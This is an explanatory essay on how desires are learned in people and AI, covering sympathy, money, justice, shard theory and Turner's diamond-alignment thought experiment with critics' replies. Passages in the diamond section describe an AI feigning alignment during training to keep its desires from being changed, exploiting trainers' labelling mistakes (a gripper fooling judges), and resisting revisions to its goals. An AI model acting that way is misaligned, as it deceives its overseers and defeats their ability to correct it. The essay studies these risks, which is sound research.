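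Sympathy Reward also gives people a reason to look away. If a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, people can feel better by helping or by thinking about something else. They can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is doing fine, doesn't matter or deserves it. Byrnes asks why anyone keeps paying attention, and his answer includes anxiety, love and pride in being compassionate. A reward for smiles would give people less reason to look away, because a sad face would only mean no reward.

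People do often avoid empathy. Cameron and colleagues (2019) ran 11 studies, with 1,204 participants in total, who repeatedly chose between trying to share the feelings of a person in a photograph and describing the person. Participants tended to choose describing. Cameron and colleagues attribute this mainly to the mental effort empathy takes, and participants avoided empathy less when they were led to think they were good at it. So the finding doesn't clearly support Byrnes's explanation.

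Other evidence suggests that distress matters at least as much as smiles. Marsh and colleagues (2014) compared 19 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with 20 who hadn't. The donors' right amygdala was larger on average and responded more to fearful faces. This is consistent with a circuit that responds to other people's displeasure, and a theory based on smiles alone wouldn't predict it. However, the groups were small, and the donors were scanned only after donating, so the study can't show whether these brain differences came before their altruism.

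Byrnes says he is very confident that the brain has inborn detectors of other people and learned predictors that extend their reach. But he calls the specific circuit for compassion and spite speculative and "oversimplified at best", and nobody has found the neurons that would form it. He has kept revising his views. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint, reached its third version in May 2026, and in June he marked most of an older post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, as not worth reading any more.

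### Concern for people one has never met

If you care about a stranger in another country who has never smiled at you and never will, the smile proposal has to explain your concern by generalisation. Rewards from familiar people strengthened thoughts containing the concept of a person being happy or safe, and the same concept is active when you think of the stranger. This could certainly start the concern, but it is harder to explain why the concern lasts. Years of such thoughts bring no smile, so a learner that can distinguish strangers abroad from friends at home should gradually stop caring about the strangers.

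Byrnes's account deals with this better. Believing that the stranger is suffering is unpleasant now, whether or not any news of her arrives, so the desire has a continuing reward to track. The account can also explain why the concern is usually weak. When a reader asked about the identified-victim effect, Byrnes replied that a news article about an earthquake across the world is several steps removed from the sights and sounds that the inborn circuits respond to. The reader pointed out that stage fright grows with the size of the audience, while compassion doesn't grow with the number of victims. Byrnes answered that a performer can look from one real face to the next.

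Answers like these show how flexible the account is. The same reader said he couldn't tell whether the answers came from a consistent model or were just things that could work, and he proposed several experiments. Byrnes admitted that he could easily explain either result, so he doubted that any experiment of this kind would be worth running. His advantage over Pope and Turner therefore rests on the argument about unlearning and hardly at all on experiments with people.

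Some of the missing evidence comes from rats. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues (2014) found that rats would open a restrainer to free an unfamiliar rat of their own strain, but not one of another strain. After living with one rat of the other strain for two weeks, they also freed strangers of that strain. Rats raised from birth with the other strain helped rats of that strain but not of their own. So which strangers a rat helps depends on which rats it has lived with, and it will help rats that have never done anything for it.

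Both theories can explain this result. Pope and Turner would say that good times with the cagemate strengthened a concept broad enough to include others like it. Byrnes would say that living together led the rat to treat the whole strain as friends. He admits that the rats may not need his circuit, because a freed rat might make a happy squeak that other rats find rewarding. Their response to the squeak would be the rat equivalent of a smile detector, so the smile proposal would be a good account of rats even if explaining people requires something more.

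The best way to look for a difference in people would be to study kindness that gets no response. Some charities send sponsors photographs and letters from the child they support, and a charity could stop sending them to a random half of its sponsors. If smiles sustain the concern and the brain learns by predicting reward, those sponsors should gradually lose interest even if they receive regular proof that the child is doing well. If believing that the child is well is rewarding in itself, that proof should be enough to keep them interested.

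## Money and justice: desires learned through culture and language

No inborn circuit detects a banknote or a fair verdict. Yet people spend much of their lives earning money, and some have gone to prison for the sake of justice. Pope and Turner don't try to explain such desires in their main essay. They say it leaves out learned rewards, imitation, "cultural osmosis" and the influence of moral philosophy.

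Much of what adults want falls into that gap. A sugar circuit may help explain why a woman has a biscuit with her coffee, and rewards for smiles may help explain why she rings her sister. But she also wants to be on time, get promoted, pay off her mortgage and see a colleague get the credit he deserves. She learned about these things from other people, and they mostly bring her money, approval or a sense of having done right. Of those three, only approval has a proposed inborn circuit, in Byrnes's account. Other theories have left a similar gap. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, argue that research on values in general has neglected the mechanisms by which culture shapes them.

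### How a poker chip becomes worth working for

In the 1930s John Wolfe, a psychologist at Yale, taught six young chimpanzees to put poker chips into a machine that gave them a grape for each one. Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947) describes the results for general readers. At first the chimpanzees were less interested in the chips than in their toys. Once the chips bought grapes, the animals scrambled for them and stole them from one another, and within days they ignored brass slugs that fitted the slot but bought nothing. They had already learned to lift a heavy handle for grapes, and they lifted it just as readily for chips but did no work for slugs. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite two other studies, including one by Cowles in 1937, in which chimpanzees also responded to tokens much as they did to food.

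A chip can act as a reward if the brain learns from changes in how much reward it expects. In the value-based methods discussed earlier, each step changes the value of the current situation by

ΔV(now) = (learning rate) × (r + γV(next) − V(now))

Here r is any reward that arrives at that step, V(next) is the value of the situation that follows, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a grape is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The first exchange raises the value of holding a chip from 0 to 0.5, and the second raises it to 0.75. If the chimpanzee then lifts a new handle and gets a chip, no grape arrives, so r is 0, but V(next) is 0.75. The chip alone therefore reinforces lifting the handle, raising its value by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.34.

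Two of the chimpanzees, Moos and Bimba, worked for chips they couldn't spend until the next day. This is hard to explain if a grape strengthens only what came shortly before it. But Velt, another of the six, refused to work if he had to keep his chips for an hour.

A chip's appeal also depended on what the animal needed. *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which Wolfe let three chimpanzees choose between yellow chips for water and black chips for peanuts, after 16 hours without food or 16 hours without water. All three generally chose the chip that bought what they were short of. A single stored value for each chip can't explain this. But Wolfe switched between hunger and thirst every two days, so the chimpanzees, unlike the salt-deficient rats, could have learned from experience which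 chip was better in which state.

Money can buy many things, and the psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in 1953 that a token like this should be a stronger and more durable reward, because its owner will nearly always need at least one of them. DeFulio and colleagues tested this with pigeons that pecked keys to earn small lights as tokens. Some lights could be exchanged for food, some for water, and white ones for either. When the pigeons were short of water and every token took the same number of pecks to earn, they earned more white ones than any other kind. DeFulio and colleagues call this the first lasting effect of its kind in animals other than humans, and they say little is known about what makes such rewards work.

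### Money that nobody will spend

The same learning rule could explain why some people go on wanting money long after they have more than they could ever use. Someone who puts a banknote in a drawer gets no reward that day, but she still has the note the next morning, so V(next) is the same as V(now). The error is only −0.1V, and the note loses 5 per cent of its value. If she tries to spend it and every shop refuses, nothing of value follows, so the error is −V and the note loses half its value at once. By hoarding the note, she avoids this larger loss. She also needn't spend much to keep the desire strong, because each note she spends renews the value of money in general.

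Wolfe's experiment doesn't show that this happens. When Moos started with no chips, he usually lifted the handle at least 100 times in ten minutes, and once he earned 185 chips. When he was given 30 chips before starting, he lifted it 13 times. That suggests he wanted chips for the grapes they would buy and felt less need for more once he had some. But on the day he earned 185, he kept going after he had 30, so the size of his pile can't be the whole explanation. And because Moos expected to spend his chips, we can't learn much about misers from him anyway.

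In *Overearning* (2013), Hsee and colleagues let volunteers either listen to pleasant music or earn chocolates by listening to an unpleasant noise. The volunteers knew they couldn't take any chocolates with them when they left. Those who could earn quickly earned about 11 chocolates on average and ate fewer than half of them. They gave up music for chocolates they didn't want, which looks more like a habit of earning than planning. But the session lasted only minutes, and the volunteers may have misjudged how much they would eat.

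Learned reward may not be the only reason people hoard money. Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, argue that money also acts like a drug, by stimulating motives that evolved for other purposes. The motives they suggest are instincts for exchanging favours and for playing with objects. If they are right, the desire for money comes partly from inborn motives that the learning rule leaves out.

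### Learning what is fair

Justice has no equivalent of the grape machine. Pope and Turner could start their explanation with smiles, since a girl who shares her sweets equally will often see her friend smile. But a just decision may please nobody in sight, as when a referee awards a penalty against the home team. It is also hard to see how rewards for sharing sweets would make her care about wages, prison sentences and the right to vote. A child could see little in common between these, but people talk about all of them in the same terms.

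Beren Millidge, who draws on neuroscience and machine learning, makes such talk the centre of his account. He agrees with much of shard theory, but he argues in a comment on it that human values mainly come from a long process of social construction and reach each person through language. Inborn drives ground them only loosely. His essay *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes a mechanism, though he expects many of its details to be wrong:

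1. A child learns to predict what people say, much as a language model learns to predict text. She acquires concepts such as "fair", "cheat" and "deserve" because people constantly use them to explain and judge behaviour.
2. People use "fair" alongside words like "good" and "right", so her world model represents these concepts as similar.
3. Rewards have already given "good" and "right" a positive value. The brain's estimates of reward extend to similar concepts, so "fair" becomes attractive too.
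4. Praise and criticism strengthen the attraction, and she forms habits of thinking about what is fair.

The third step can work without any new reward. Millidge suggests that each concept is roughly a point in a space, described by a list of numbers. Suppose one of these numbers measures similarity to "good", and rewards have taught the brain to add one unit of value for each unit of similarity. If years of listening move "fair" from 0.1 to 0.7 on this scale, its value rises by 0.6. Millidge thinks most propaganda works this way, by repeating a phrase next to things the audience already likes.

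Experiments support a modest version of this. In 1958 Staats and Staats showed students the names of nationalities, such as Dutch and Swedish, and paired each with pleasant or unpleasant spoken words. The students later rated a nationality more favourably if its name had been paired with pleasant words. Hofmann and colleagues (2010) combined many later experiments on this kind of pairing and found an average effect of about half a standard deviation. The effect was larger in people who had noticed the pairings, so this learning may be less automatic than Millidge suggests. Rating the Swedes more highly also doesn't show that someone would make a sacrifice for them.

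Millidge gives prediction a larger role than Pope and Turner do. In Pope and Turner's example, a baby who learns to predict juice gains a neutral concept, and juice becomes attractive to her because of the sugar. But a child can hardly learn to predict how people use the word "unfair" without learning that they disapprove of what they call unfair. Culture supplies the concept and much of the approval together, and reward mainly has to make the approval matter to her. This needs little deliberate teaching. Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, points out that adults unintentionally reveal their moral views through emotional reactions and loaded words, and that children can learn from these.

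Pope and Turner's mechanism could produce some of this too. If "fair" and "good" share features in the world model, rewards that strengthen one will partly strengthen the other. The disagreement is then about how much of a person's concern for justice comes from this overlap, which nobody has measured.

Someone can also know what others approve of without caring about it. Aharoni and colleagues (2012) asked 109 prisoners which acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did. Those with high scores had apparently learned the moral concepts as well as the others, so predicting how people talk isn't enough to make someone care. Millidge can reply that their reward learning was unusual, but that would make inborn drives more important to his account than "loosely" suggests.

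Some sense of fairness also appears before children can say much. Schmidt and Sommerville (2011) found that 15-month-olds looked longer when an adult divided food unequally between two people than when the shares were equal. Byrnes doubts that words have a special role, since people can value one meaning of a word and not another. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he mostly means abstract concepts, which language helps shape. This position is easier to defend, but it brings him closer to Pope and Turner. Deaf children whose parents don't sign could help settle how much language matters, because they see plenty of sharing and smiling but may get little language for years. If language supplies most of the concept of justice, these children should acquire the concept late.

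Millidge also thinks culture has most influence when life is easy. A hungry person gets strong and frequent rewards for finding food, but a person who is warm and fed gets much less guidance from her inborn circuits. She instead asks what she *should* do, and she has learned the answer from her culture. Byrnes objects that a well-fed person still wants to impress her friends, and that this drive is as basic as hunger. Millidge accepts that status can be an inborn reward, but he thinks people pursue it through values they have learned.

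Another critic of shard theory goes further and argues that people learn even planning by imitation. Byrnes used the example of ordering a favourite cake a week ahead. The critic likes cake too but had never thought of ordering it so early, and suggests that Byrnes picked up the habit from other people. The critic doubts that a brain could learn on its own to connect an order with a cake that arrives a week later.

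### What should differ between cultures

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, starts from the observation that an argument can quickly change what people do. Someone who has given to local charities since childhood may read that her money would do more good abroad, and start giving there instead. If shards only competed by strength, this new concern should lose to one reinforced for decades. Ruthenis therefore adds a planner that tries to satisfy all of a person's shards as far as possible. The planner must first interpret the shards, and more than one interpretation is possible. A man brought up to keep his promises might come to see keeping them as a duty, or only as a good way of making people happy.

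Ruthenis concludes that everyone shares a stable core beneath their very different desires. A religious convert and someone who has lost their faith disagree about God, but both are still trying to live a life that satisfies them.

Pope and Turner should expect people across cultures to share values wherever children learn the same concepts early and get similar rewards. Millidge should expect values to depend on how the people around a child talk, except where basic needs lead everyone to the same values. Ruthenis allows particular values to vary just as much, but expects the underlying aim to stay the same.

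Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared surveys that asked people how important various values were as guiding principles in their lives. The surveys covered representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, teachers from 56, and students from 54. The average ranking was much the same across nations. The three groups of values ranked highest were caring for people close to you, thinking for yourself, and concern for everyone's welfare, which includes social justice. Power, which includes wealth, was among the least important.

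This agreement counts against the idea that culture can make people value almost anything. Millidge makes a weaker claim, since he thinks moral concepts developed partly to keep large groups cooperating, which every society has to do. The low rank of wealth also shows a weakness of the surveys. People may rank it low because they want money only for what it buys, or because they have learned that it sounds bad to rank it higher.

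Values can also diverge, as Jackson and Medvedev found in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), which analysed surveys of more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Views on tolerance and self-expression diverged the most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest, while countries near each other became more alike. Values are partly heritable within a country, but genes can't have changed much in 40 years. The pattern fits Millidge's account fairly well, because neighbours share more of their culture, and he thinks culture has more influence where life is easier, as it is in rich countries. It could also fit Pope and Turner's account, since wealth changes which actions bring rewards.

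For justice, children's choices are more informative than surveys. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested pairs of children in seven countries. One child could accept a division of treats or reject it, leaving both with none. By middle childhood, children in all seven countries tended to reject divisions that gave them less than their partner. Older children also tended to reject divisions that gave them more, but only in Canada, the United States and Uganda. Wanting treats can't by itself explain why children reject a smaller share, because rejecting it leaves them with none. Since children did this in all seven countries, it doesn't seem to depend on one culture's way of talking about fairness. Culture seems to matter more for whether children also object to unfairness in their own favour. Ruthenis's planner is compatible with either result, since it can satisfy whatever desires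 a child has.

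## Diamonds: a plan to make an AI want one particular thing

If prediction and reward together determine what people come to want, someone who controlled both should be able to produce a chosen desire. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how a designer might train an AI to want diamonds. It is a thought experiment that nobody has carried out. Turner made up many of the details and expected many of them to be wrong, and he thought advanced AI was more likely to come from language models than from this kind of training. But the plan has to specify things that his account of human desires leaves open, such as which concepts the learner already has when reward begins.

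Turner chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. Making the AI want diamonds, and not something that merely accompanies them in training, is still the difficult part. The AI doesn't have to be decent for the plan to succeed. In Turner's story it kills everyone, and he still counts the training as a success because the AI goes on to make a great many diamonds.

Other researchers had posed the harder problem of how to build an AI that only wants to make as many diamonds as possible. Turner thinks such a maximiser is a poor fit for how learning produces desires. He aims instead for an agent that makes lots of diamonds but may also want other things, as people who love music do.

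### Giving the AI a concept of diamonds

Training begins without reward. A large network learns to predict images and other data, and then learns to imitate recordings of people moving through simulated places. The data include more diamonds than usual, and some of the people walk towards diamonds because they want them. To predict all this well, the network needs some representation of a diamond. By the time reward begins, the AI can control a robot and already has a concept of diamonds, which the designer hopes it will come to want.

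Turner is confident that this concept will resemble ours partly because of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, different learners in the same world tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts, because the same regularities help all of them predict it. Diamonds are very hard, expensive and likely to end up in rings, so a learner that groups them together can predict several things about a stone at once. If the hypothesis holds for diamonds, the designer doesn't have to define them. One reader of the proposal thought Turner vastly overestimated how natural the concept is.

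The plan also needs concepts to form in a predictable order. Turner cites a finding that neural networks with different designs learn to classify the examples in a dataset in much the same order, with stronger networks learning what weaker ones learn before going further. The researchers found no real dataset where this failed, though they could construct artificial ones. Turner adds that crows reach developmental milestones in roughly the same order as human babies. This gives some support to the assumption that people with different experiences learn concepts in a similar order. But the network finding is about which examples are classified correctly first, and two networks could classify the same picture correctly using different concepts.

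### Attaching a desire to the concept

Next, the trainers reward the AI for going near a diamond. It already does so sometimes, because it is imitating people who did. After a batch of attempts, a policy-gradient method like the one in the juice calculation changes the network to make the rewarded actions more likely. Turner expects the easiest change to be connecting the network's existing concept of a diamond to its existing ability to move towards what it sees.

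A diamond is also a gem, a shiny thing and an object. All these concepts may be active when the reward arrives, so any of them could gain credit, just as the baby's concept of sweetness could gain as much as her concept of juice. Turner proposes swapping the diamond for other things and penalising the AI for approaching them. Penalties for approaching sapphires should weaken its attraction to gems in general. Penalties for approaching a shiny white object that isn't a diamond should weaken its attraction to shiny things, and penalties for approaching a group of chairs should weaken its attraction to objects. The trainers could also look inside the network for the features that a diamond activates, and keep changing the scenes until only the diamond feature distinguishes rewarded approaches from penalised ones.

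Another suggestion is to put a sign with the word "diamond" under the diamond, so that the concept becomes more strongly active. But the AI might learn to approach the sign, so the trainers would have to put the same sign under some of the sapphires too.

Swapping has no counterpart in the theory of human desires. Nobody systematically replaces a baby's juice with other sweet things and penalises her for reaching for them. If people come to want objects more than the sensations that accompany them, they do so without a trainer to separate the two. So even if the plan worked, it would show that reward can attach a desire to a chosen concept under controlled conditions, but not that this happens by itself in childhood.

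The swaps have to come early, while the AI doesn't know about its training and what it approaches is a fair guide to what attracts it. An AI that understood its training could behave as the trainers wished while wanting something else, to keep them from changing its real desires.

Turner doesn't think the trainers need to decide how pure a diamond has to be or which arrangements of atoms count. The more strongly something activates the AI's diamond concept, the more it attracts the AI, so typical diamonds should attract it most. People presumably come to love diamonds without having an exact definition of them in their reward circuits.

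### Keeping the concept as the AI learns more

The trainers then give the AI harder tasks, such as winning chess games and solving mazes, with a diamond and a reward at the end of each. They also reward it for preferring a 50 per cent chance of five diamonds to a certain two. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so these rewards favour a desire for more diamonds over a desire just to be near one.

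Meanwhile, the AI continues to learn by prediction and may form concepts that no person has. Some of these might predict reward as well as "diamond" does. Turner expects the diamond concept to keep its influence because it already guides the AI to rewards. It would therefore keep getting the credit for those rewards, leaving little for new concepts, much as in blocking.

However, this protection is weakest when the AI faces something new. In the juice calculation, the late feature gained little because the baby was already grabbing nine times in ten. If a harder maze cut the AI's chance of doing the right thing to one half, the same rule would add 0.5 to every active feature, old or new. The plan consists largely of hard tasks, so newer concepts would have more opportunities to gain strength.

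One commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* doubted that early concepts would have much of an advantage in very large networks. Each step of training strengthens everything that would have contributed to the right result, not only what succeeded before. The commenter suspected that very large networks come close to weighing all the hypotheses that fit the data. If so, it would hardly matter which concept came first, and the ordering conjecture would fail for them. The commenter also found it too good to be true that real training would fall short of this ideal in exactly the ways a designer needs. Turner replied that this is no reason for the plan to fail, since the way human brains learn may give people the same useful properties.

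Another reader asked why solving mazes wouldn't produce a desire that has nothing to do with diamonds. In the reader's simplified version of shard theory, the AI chooses its actions with probabilities

softmax(Σ aᵢ(o) fᵢ(o))

where o is what the AI observes, fᵢ(o) is how strongly shard i favours each action, and aᵢ(o) is how active that shard is. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities. When a maze appears, training could extend the diamond shard to deal with mazes, or it could reduce that shard's activity in mazes and build a new shard for them. If training kept building new shards, the diamond shard might eventually lose all its influence. Turner accepts that this is possible but considers it a matter of degree. Taking up a new hobby doesn't usually wipe out what a person already values, and an AI that likes both mazes and diamonds will still make diamonds.

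### Wentworth's objection

The researcher John Wentworth thought most of the individual pieces of Turner's story were right, but he saw a fatal flaw in its assumption that the trainers always reward the right things. He argued that if their labels (decisions to reward or penalise an approach) contain mistakes, the AI may come to want whatever fits the labels.

Wentworth first made this argument about the labelling process as a whole. He argued that once the AI has a concept of how the trainers decide, that concept will predict reward even where "diamond" gets it wrong, so it will be reinforced more. Pope replied that learners rarely acquire such concepts by themselves, just as people don't discover their reward circuits by noticing what feels good. When people do guess at a hidden cause, they often guess wrongly, like those who blamed natural disasters on angry gods. Turner added that when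 reward begins, the AI already has a concept of a diamond but has never encountered the trainers' labelling. This applies the ordering conjecture to the labelling process instead of the reward circuit.

Wentworth then pointed out that the AI doesn't need to understand the labelling process if the trainers' mistakes follow a simple pattern. In one experiment, an AI learned to fool human judges without needing to understand them, by holding a robotic gripper in front of a ball so that the gripper seemed to be grabbing it.

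This version of the objection depends on how short a rule is when expressed in the AI's own concepts. Wentworth compares those concepts to words and a desire to a sentence built from them. "Diamond" may be one word, but "approach diamonds" takes several, including, he thinks, one for the AI itself or at least for the body it controls. "Make more diamonds" would need other words. So the intended rule is longer than it looks, and a rule that exploits the trainers' mistakes may be hardly any longer.

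Turner answered that his plan already allowed for this, because the AI would have learned by imitating people how to approach things. He also doubted that the AI needs a concept of itself to want diamonds nearby, as long as it can represent the space around it.

Wentworth's main example is a concept that covers both real diamonds and fakes good enough to fool most people. Both are used in the same sort of jewellery, so a learner could easily find it useful to group them. The natural abstraction hypothesis is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because a concept can be natural without being the one the designer intended.

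### A thousand labels

Suppose the AI encounters 1,000 objects during the swaps. The trainers reward it for approaching any of 520 objects, which are 500 diamonds and 20 pieces of a particular kind of glass that they mistake for diamond. They penalise it for approaching the other 480, which are 100 gems of other kinds, 100 other shiny things and 280 dull objects such as chairs. A rule gets a label right if an AI following it would approach an object that earns a reward or avoid one that earns a penalty.

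| Rule | Labels right | Labels wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approach everything | 520 | 480 |
| Approach shiny things | 800 | 200 |
| Approach gems | 880 | 120 |
| Approach diamonds | 980 | 20 |
| Approach diamonds and that kind of glass | 1,000 | 0 |
| Approach what people take for a diamond | 1,000 | 0 |

The swaps work as Turner intends against the rules "approach gems" and "approach shiny things", because both rules make far more mistakes than "approach diamonds". The swaps can't teach the AI to distinguish diamonds from the glass, because trainers who don't notice a difference will reward the AI for approaching either.

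Whether the AI learns one of the perfect rules depends on how heavily length counts against a rule. Suppose each bit of length halves a rule's weight, and each label the rule fails to match halves it again. If "and that kind of glass" takes 12 bits, the longer rule starts with 1/4,096 of the weight of "approach diamonds". But the 20 mismatches divide the weight of "approach diamonds" by about a million, so the longer rule ends up with 256 times as much weight. With only five pieces of glass, "approach diamonds" would end up with 128 times as much weight as the longer rule. "Approach what people take for a diamond" may be no longer than "approach diamonds". If so, it would come out ahead even if "approach diamonds" failed to match only one label.

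Random labeling errors are much less dangerous. Specifying 20 arbitrary exceptions among 1,000 labels takes about 138 bits, which is far more than the penalty for the 20 mistakes.

The kind of mistake the trainers make also matters. Turner asked what would go wrong if he rewarded the AI 99 per cent of the time for cut gems but only 90 per cent for uncut ones, or rewarded it less often for five minutes because he was grumpy. Wentworth replied that these examples only withhold rewards the AI should have had, which is rarely dangerous. It is worse to reward the AI for approaching a convincing fake, because this strengthens a desire for the wrong thing. Training the AI on correctly labelled fakes helps only if the trainers can recognise them.

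### Whether the best-fitting rule takes over

The calculation halves a rule's weight for each mistake, so it assumes that rules lose weight exponentially. Wentworth expected training to work roughly this way. Turner guessed that the effect of mistakes would be closer to proportional to their frequency, so a few mistakes would only slightly change the mixture of desires. He thought that desires clearly don't develop in people through exponential competition. He also objected that policy-gradient training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded actions, rather than scoring rules by how well they predict labels.

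The two learning rules from the juice example suggest that both views could be right, about different learners. Suppose the AI has one feature for "diamond" and another for "what people take for a diamond". Both are active when it sees a diamond, but only the second is active when it sees the glass. The other objects activate neither feature, so they don't affect the result. The 20 pieces of glass are spread evenly among the 500 diamonds. The AI approaches every diamond and every piece of glass, and gets a reward of 1 each time. The learning rate is 1 for direct reinforcement and 0.3 for predicting reward.

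| Learning rule | Weight of "diamond" | Weight of "what people take for a diamond" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct reinforcement | 3.22 | 4.00 |
| Predicting reward | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Under direct reinforcement, the AI is still strongly attracted to diamonds as such. It would approach a real diamond that nobody would recognise about 96 per cent of the time. Under the prediction rule, each piece of glass shifts some value from "diamond" to the broader concept, which predicts the reward every time. The value of "diamond" falls by 15 per cent with each mistake, which is the exponential decline Wentworth expected. These results favour Turner, because his plan uses direct reinforcement.

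With direct reinforcement, the timing of the mistakes also matters. The weight of "diamond" ends at 3.45 if all 20 pieces of glass come after the diamonds, but at only 1.98 if they come first, because the broader concept is already strong when the diamonds appear. Turner is therefore right to worry most about the early rewards, at least for a learner this simple.

Wentworth later said his objection didn't depend on exponential growth. The AI might end up with the best-fitting rule just because the training is long and varied, or because one desire takes full control whenever several compete. Turner admitted that exponential competition would probably ruin his story even without mistaken rewards, because a few desires would crowd out the rest. The exchange left him a little more worried about mistaken rewards.

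### Whether a mixture of desires is enough

Pope and Turner don't need the AI to want only diamonds. Pope expects training to produce many overlapping desires, each based on a slightly different idea of what a diamond is. Human trainers tend to think of diamonds as jewellery, so the AI might prefer polished stones to a huge rough slab of diamond, but it would still want diamonds.

Turner expects any desire for diamond lookalikes to stay weak because many other rewards, such as those for collecting diamonds in video games, won't strengthen it. This example may count against him, because a video game diamond contains no carbon, and rewarding the AI for collecting it should strengthen a concept that includes things that only look like diamonds.

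His more general argument is that the more desires an AI balances when it makes decisions, the better the chance that some of them are the right ones. He would much rather be certain that human values get a tenth of the future than have a 20 per cent chance that they get all of it. Wentworth thought that having many desires helped much less. If all the desires are slightly wrong, their errors are probably related, so a single kind of fake diamond could satisfy them all. Other desires that favour the same outcome could also together outweigh the desire for real diamonds.

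Turner considers an AI whose concept of a diamond has a hidden fault that makes it respond very strongly to plans for making diamond-shaped colonies of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. He argues that the AI wouldn't look for such plans, because it could foresee that searching for them wouldn't lead to diamonds. In the same way, someone who wants to spend time with friends won't look for a plan that merely fools her into thinking she is with them. This is a reasonable answer for a rare fault in a good concept. But it doesn't help with the glass, because an AI that wants what people take for diamonds would correctly predict that glass will satisfy it.

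Wentworth also pointed out that rewarding the AI for approaching diamonds doesn't reward it for making any. The AI might even come to dislike diamonds that are far away. He suggested instead rewarding it whenever it causes more diamond to exist. Turner agrees that the trainers could do this but expects a desire to acquire diamonds to lead to making them anyway. He compares this to his own wish to see Dyson swarms (huge numbers of solar collectors orbiting a star), which he has even though nobody has ever rewarded him for building one.

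### What the AI would decide on reflection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers posed the diamond maximiser problem, expected the training to produce many goals related to diamonds. The AI might want glittering things or stones cut in a certain style, or it might want to be near a diamond without caring how many diamonds exist. Rewards for chess and mazes would add goals like understanding the world and using memory efficiently. Turner replied that the AI could have these goals as well as a desire for diamonds. He agreed that this desire might not form properly and called this one of his main worries, but he thought fairly simple measures could solve it.

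Soares's other criticism concerns what happens once the AI can think about its own desires. Turner expects it to notice that they sometimes interfere with each other. For example, the sight of some nearby diamonds might make it go over to look at them and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. It could have acquired the 100 first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards, so acting more consistently would better satisfy all its diamond desires. Turner thinks the AI would therefore revise itself until its desires formed something like a single set of goals.

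Soares sees no reason why those goals should centre on diamonds. He notes that people who could never kill a hundred thousand others one by one might still be able to drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this conflict could resolve it by caring more about people who are out of sight, or less about those in front of them. People also don't always keep the desire that feels strongest. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet on reflection keep the unease and give up the mockery.

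Turner answers that an AI that mainly wants diamonds will reject any revision it expects to lead to fewer diamonds. He agrees that reflection could be sensitive to small differences and that his argument needs a mathematical theory of how desires combine. He thinks a desire like the one for mockery disappears because it directly opposes other strong desires, such as the desire to be kind, whereas a desire for diamonds competes with a desire for games mainly over resources, which the AI can divide.

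This answer assumes that the desire for diamonds controls the AI's decisions when it starts to reflect. Shard theory gives some reason to doubt this, because shards act most strongly in situations like those that formed them, and thinking about one's own mind is very different from walking up to a diamond. One commenter suggested that desires connected with planning, such as those for power or knowledge, would have more influence at that point. The answer also applies equally to a mistaken desire, so an AI that mainly wanted the glass would reject any revision that led to less glass.

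The effect of mistaken labels later in training could also depend on whether the AI first learns to exploit the trainers' mistakes or to protect its own desires. Wentworth thinks it will learn to exploit the mistakes first, because he considers protecting its desires a very advanced skill. Another reader thinks protection may come first, because the AI could learn about addiction from its early data and knows little about how the trainers choose their labels. To protect its desire for diamonds, it would mostly just have to keep pursuing them.

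### How many choices the designer has to get right

*Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (Steiner, 2023) argues that plans to use Turner's method to give an AI good values, instead of a desire for diamonds, include important choices that nobody knows how to make. If the tasks are too simple, the AI can succeed without any concept of what people value. If they get hard too quickly, it may fail to learn, or learn only a poor substitute for that concept. For example, someone who learns chess only by playing against one of the strongest programs, with a reward for each piece captured, will learn to grab pieces but not to win.

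The designer also has to choose which people the AI should be kind to, over what period, and how to reward it in moral dilemmas. Timing the AI's reflection is also difficult. In Steiner's view, an AI that reflects too early will protect simple goals that nobody intended, and one that reflects too late will already have learned to exploit flaws in the rewards.

Turner wasn't convinced that success requires hitting a narrow target between two kinds of failure. He thought it quite plausible that desires form so reliably that most sensible choices would work, even if nobody could be sure of this beforehand. Another supporter of shard theory argued that almost any set of friendly values would be enough to keep an AI from killing everyone, and that designers could adjust the rest as they went along. This supporter also doubted that reflection stops an agent's values from changing, since people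 who reflect keep changing their minds. Steiner replied that he meant something more like refusing to try heroin because you know what it would do to you, and that an AI wouldn't necessarily learn such caution just because people do.

Steiner also asked how anyone could find out whether the process is as reliable as Turner hopes. Human childhoods are some evidence that it is, since people with very different upbringings nearly all come to care about friends and food. But no designer chose those desires in advance, and parents who try to give a child a passion for something specific, such as the piano, often fail.

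## What trained neural networks come to pursue

Researchers can train several copies of a neural network that differ in one respect, such as the text they learn to predict, and compare the results. This is close to raising the same child twice and changing only what she learned before her first reward, which nobody can do. Researchers can also edit a network's internal activity while it makes a choice.

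### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement to train a network to find its way through mazes in a simple computer game. Its only input was a small colour picture of the maze. In training, a piece of cheese always lay somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, and reaching it ended the game and earned a reward of 10. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes.

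The cheese and the top right corner went together in training, so either could have gained the credit for the reward, as juice and sweetness could for the baby. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a project Turner supervised, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues separated the two by putting the cheese anywhere in the maze. The same network went to the cheese in some mazes but ignored it in others and headed for the top right corner.

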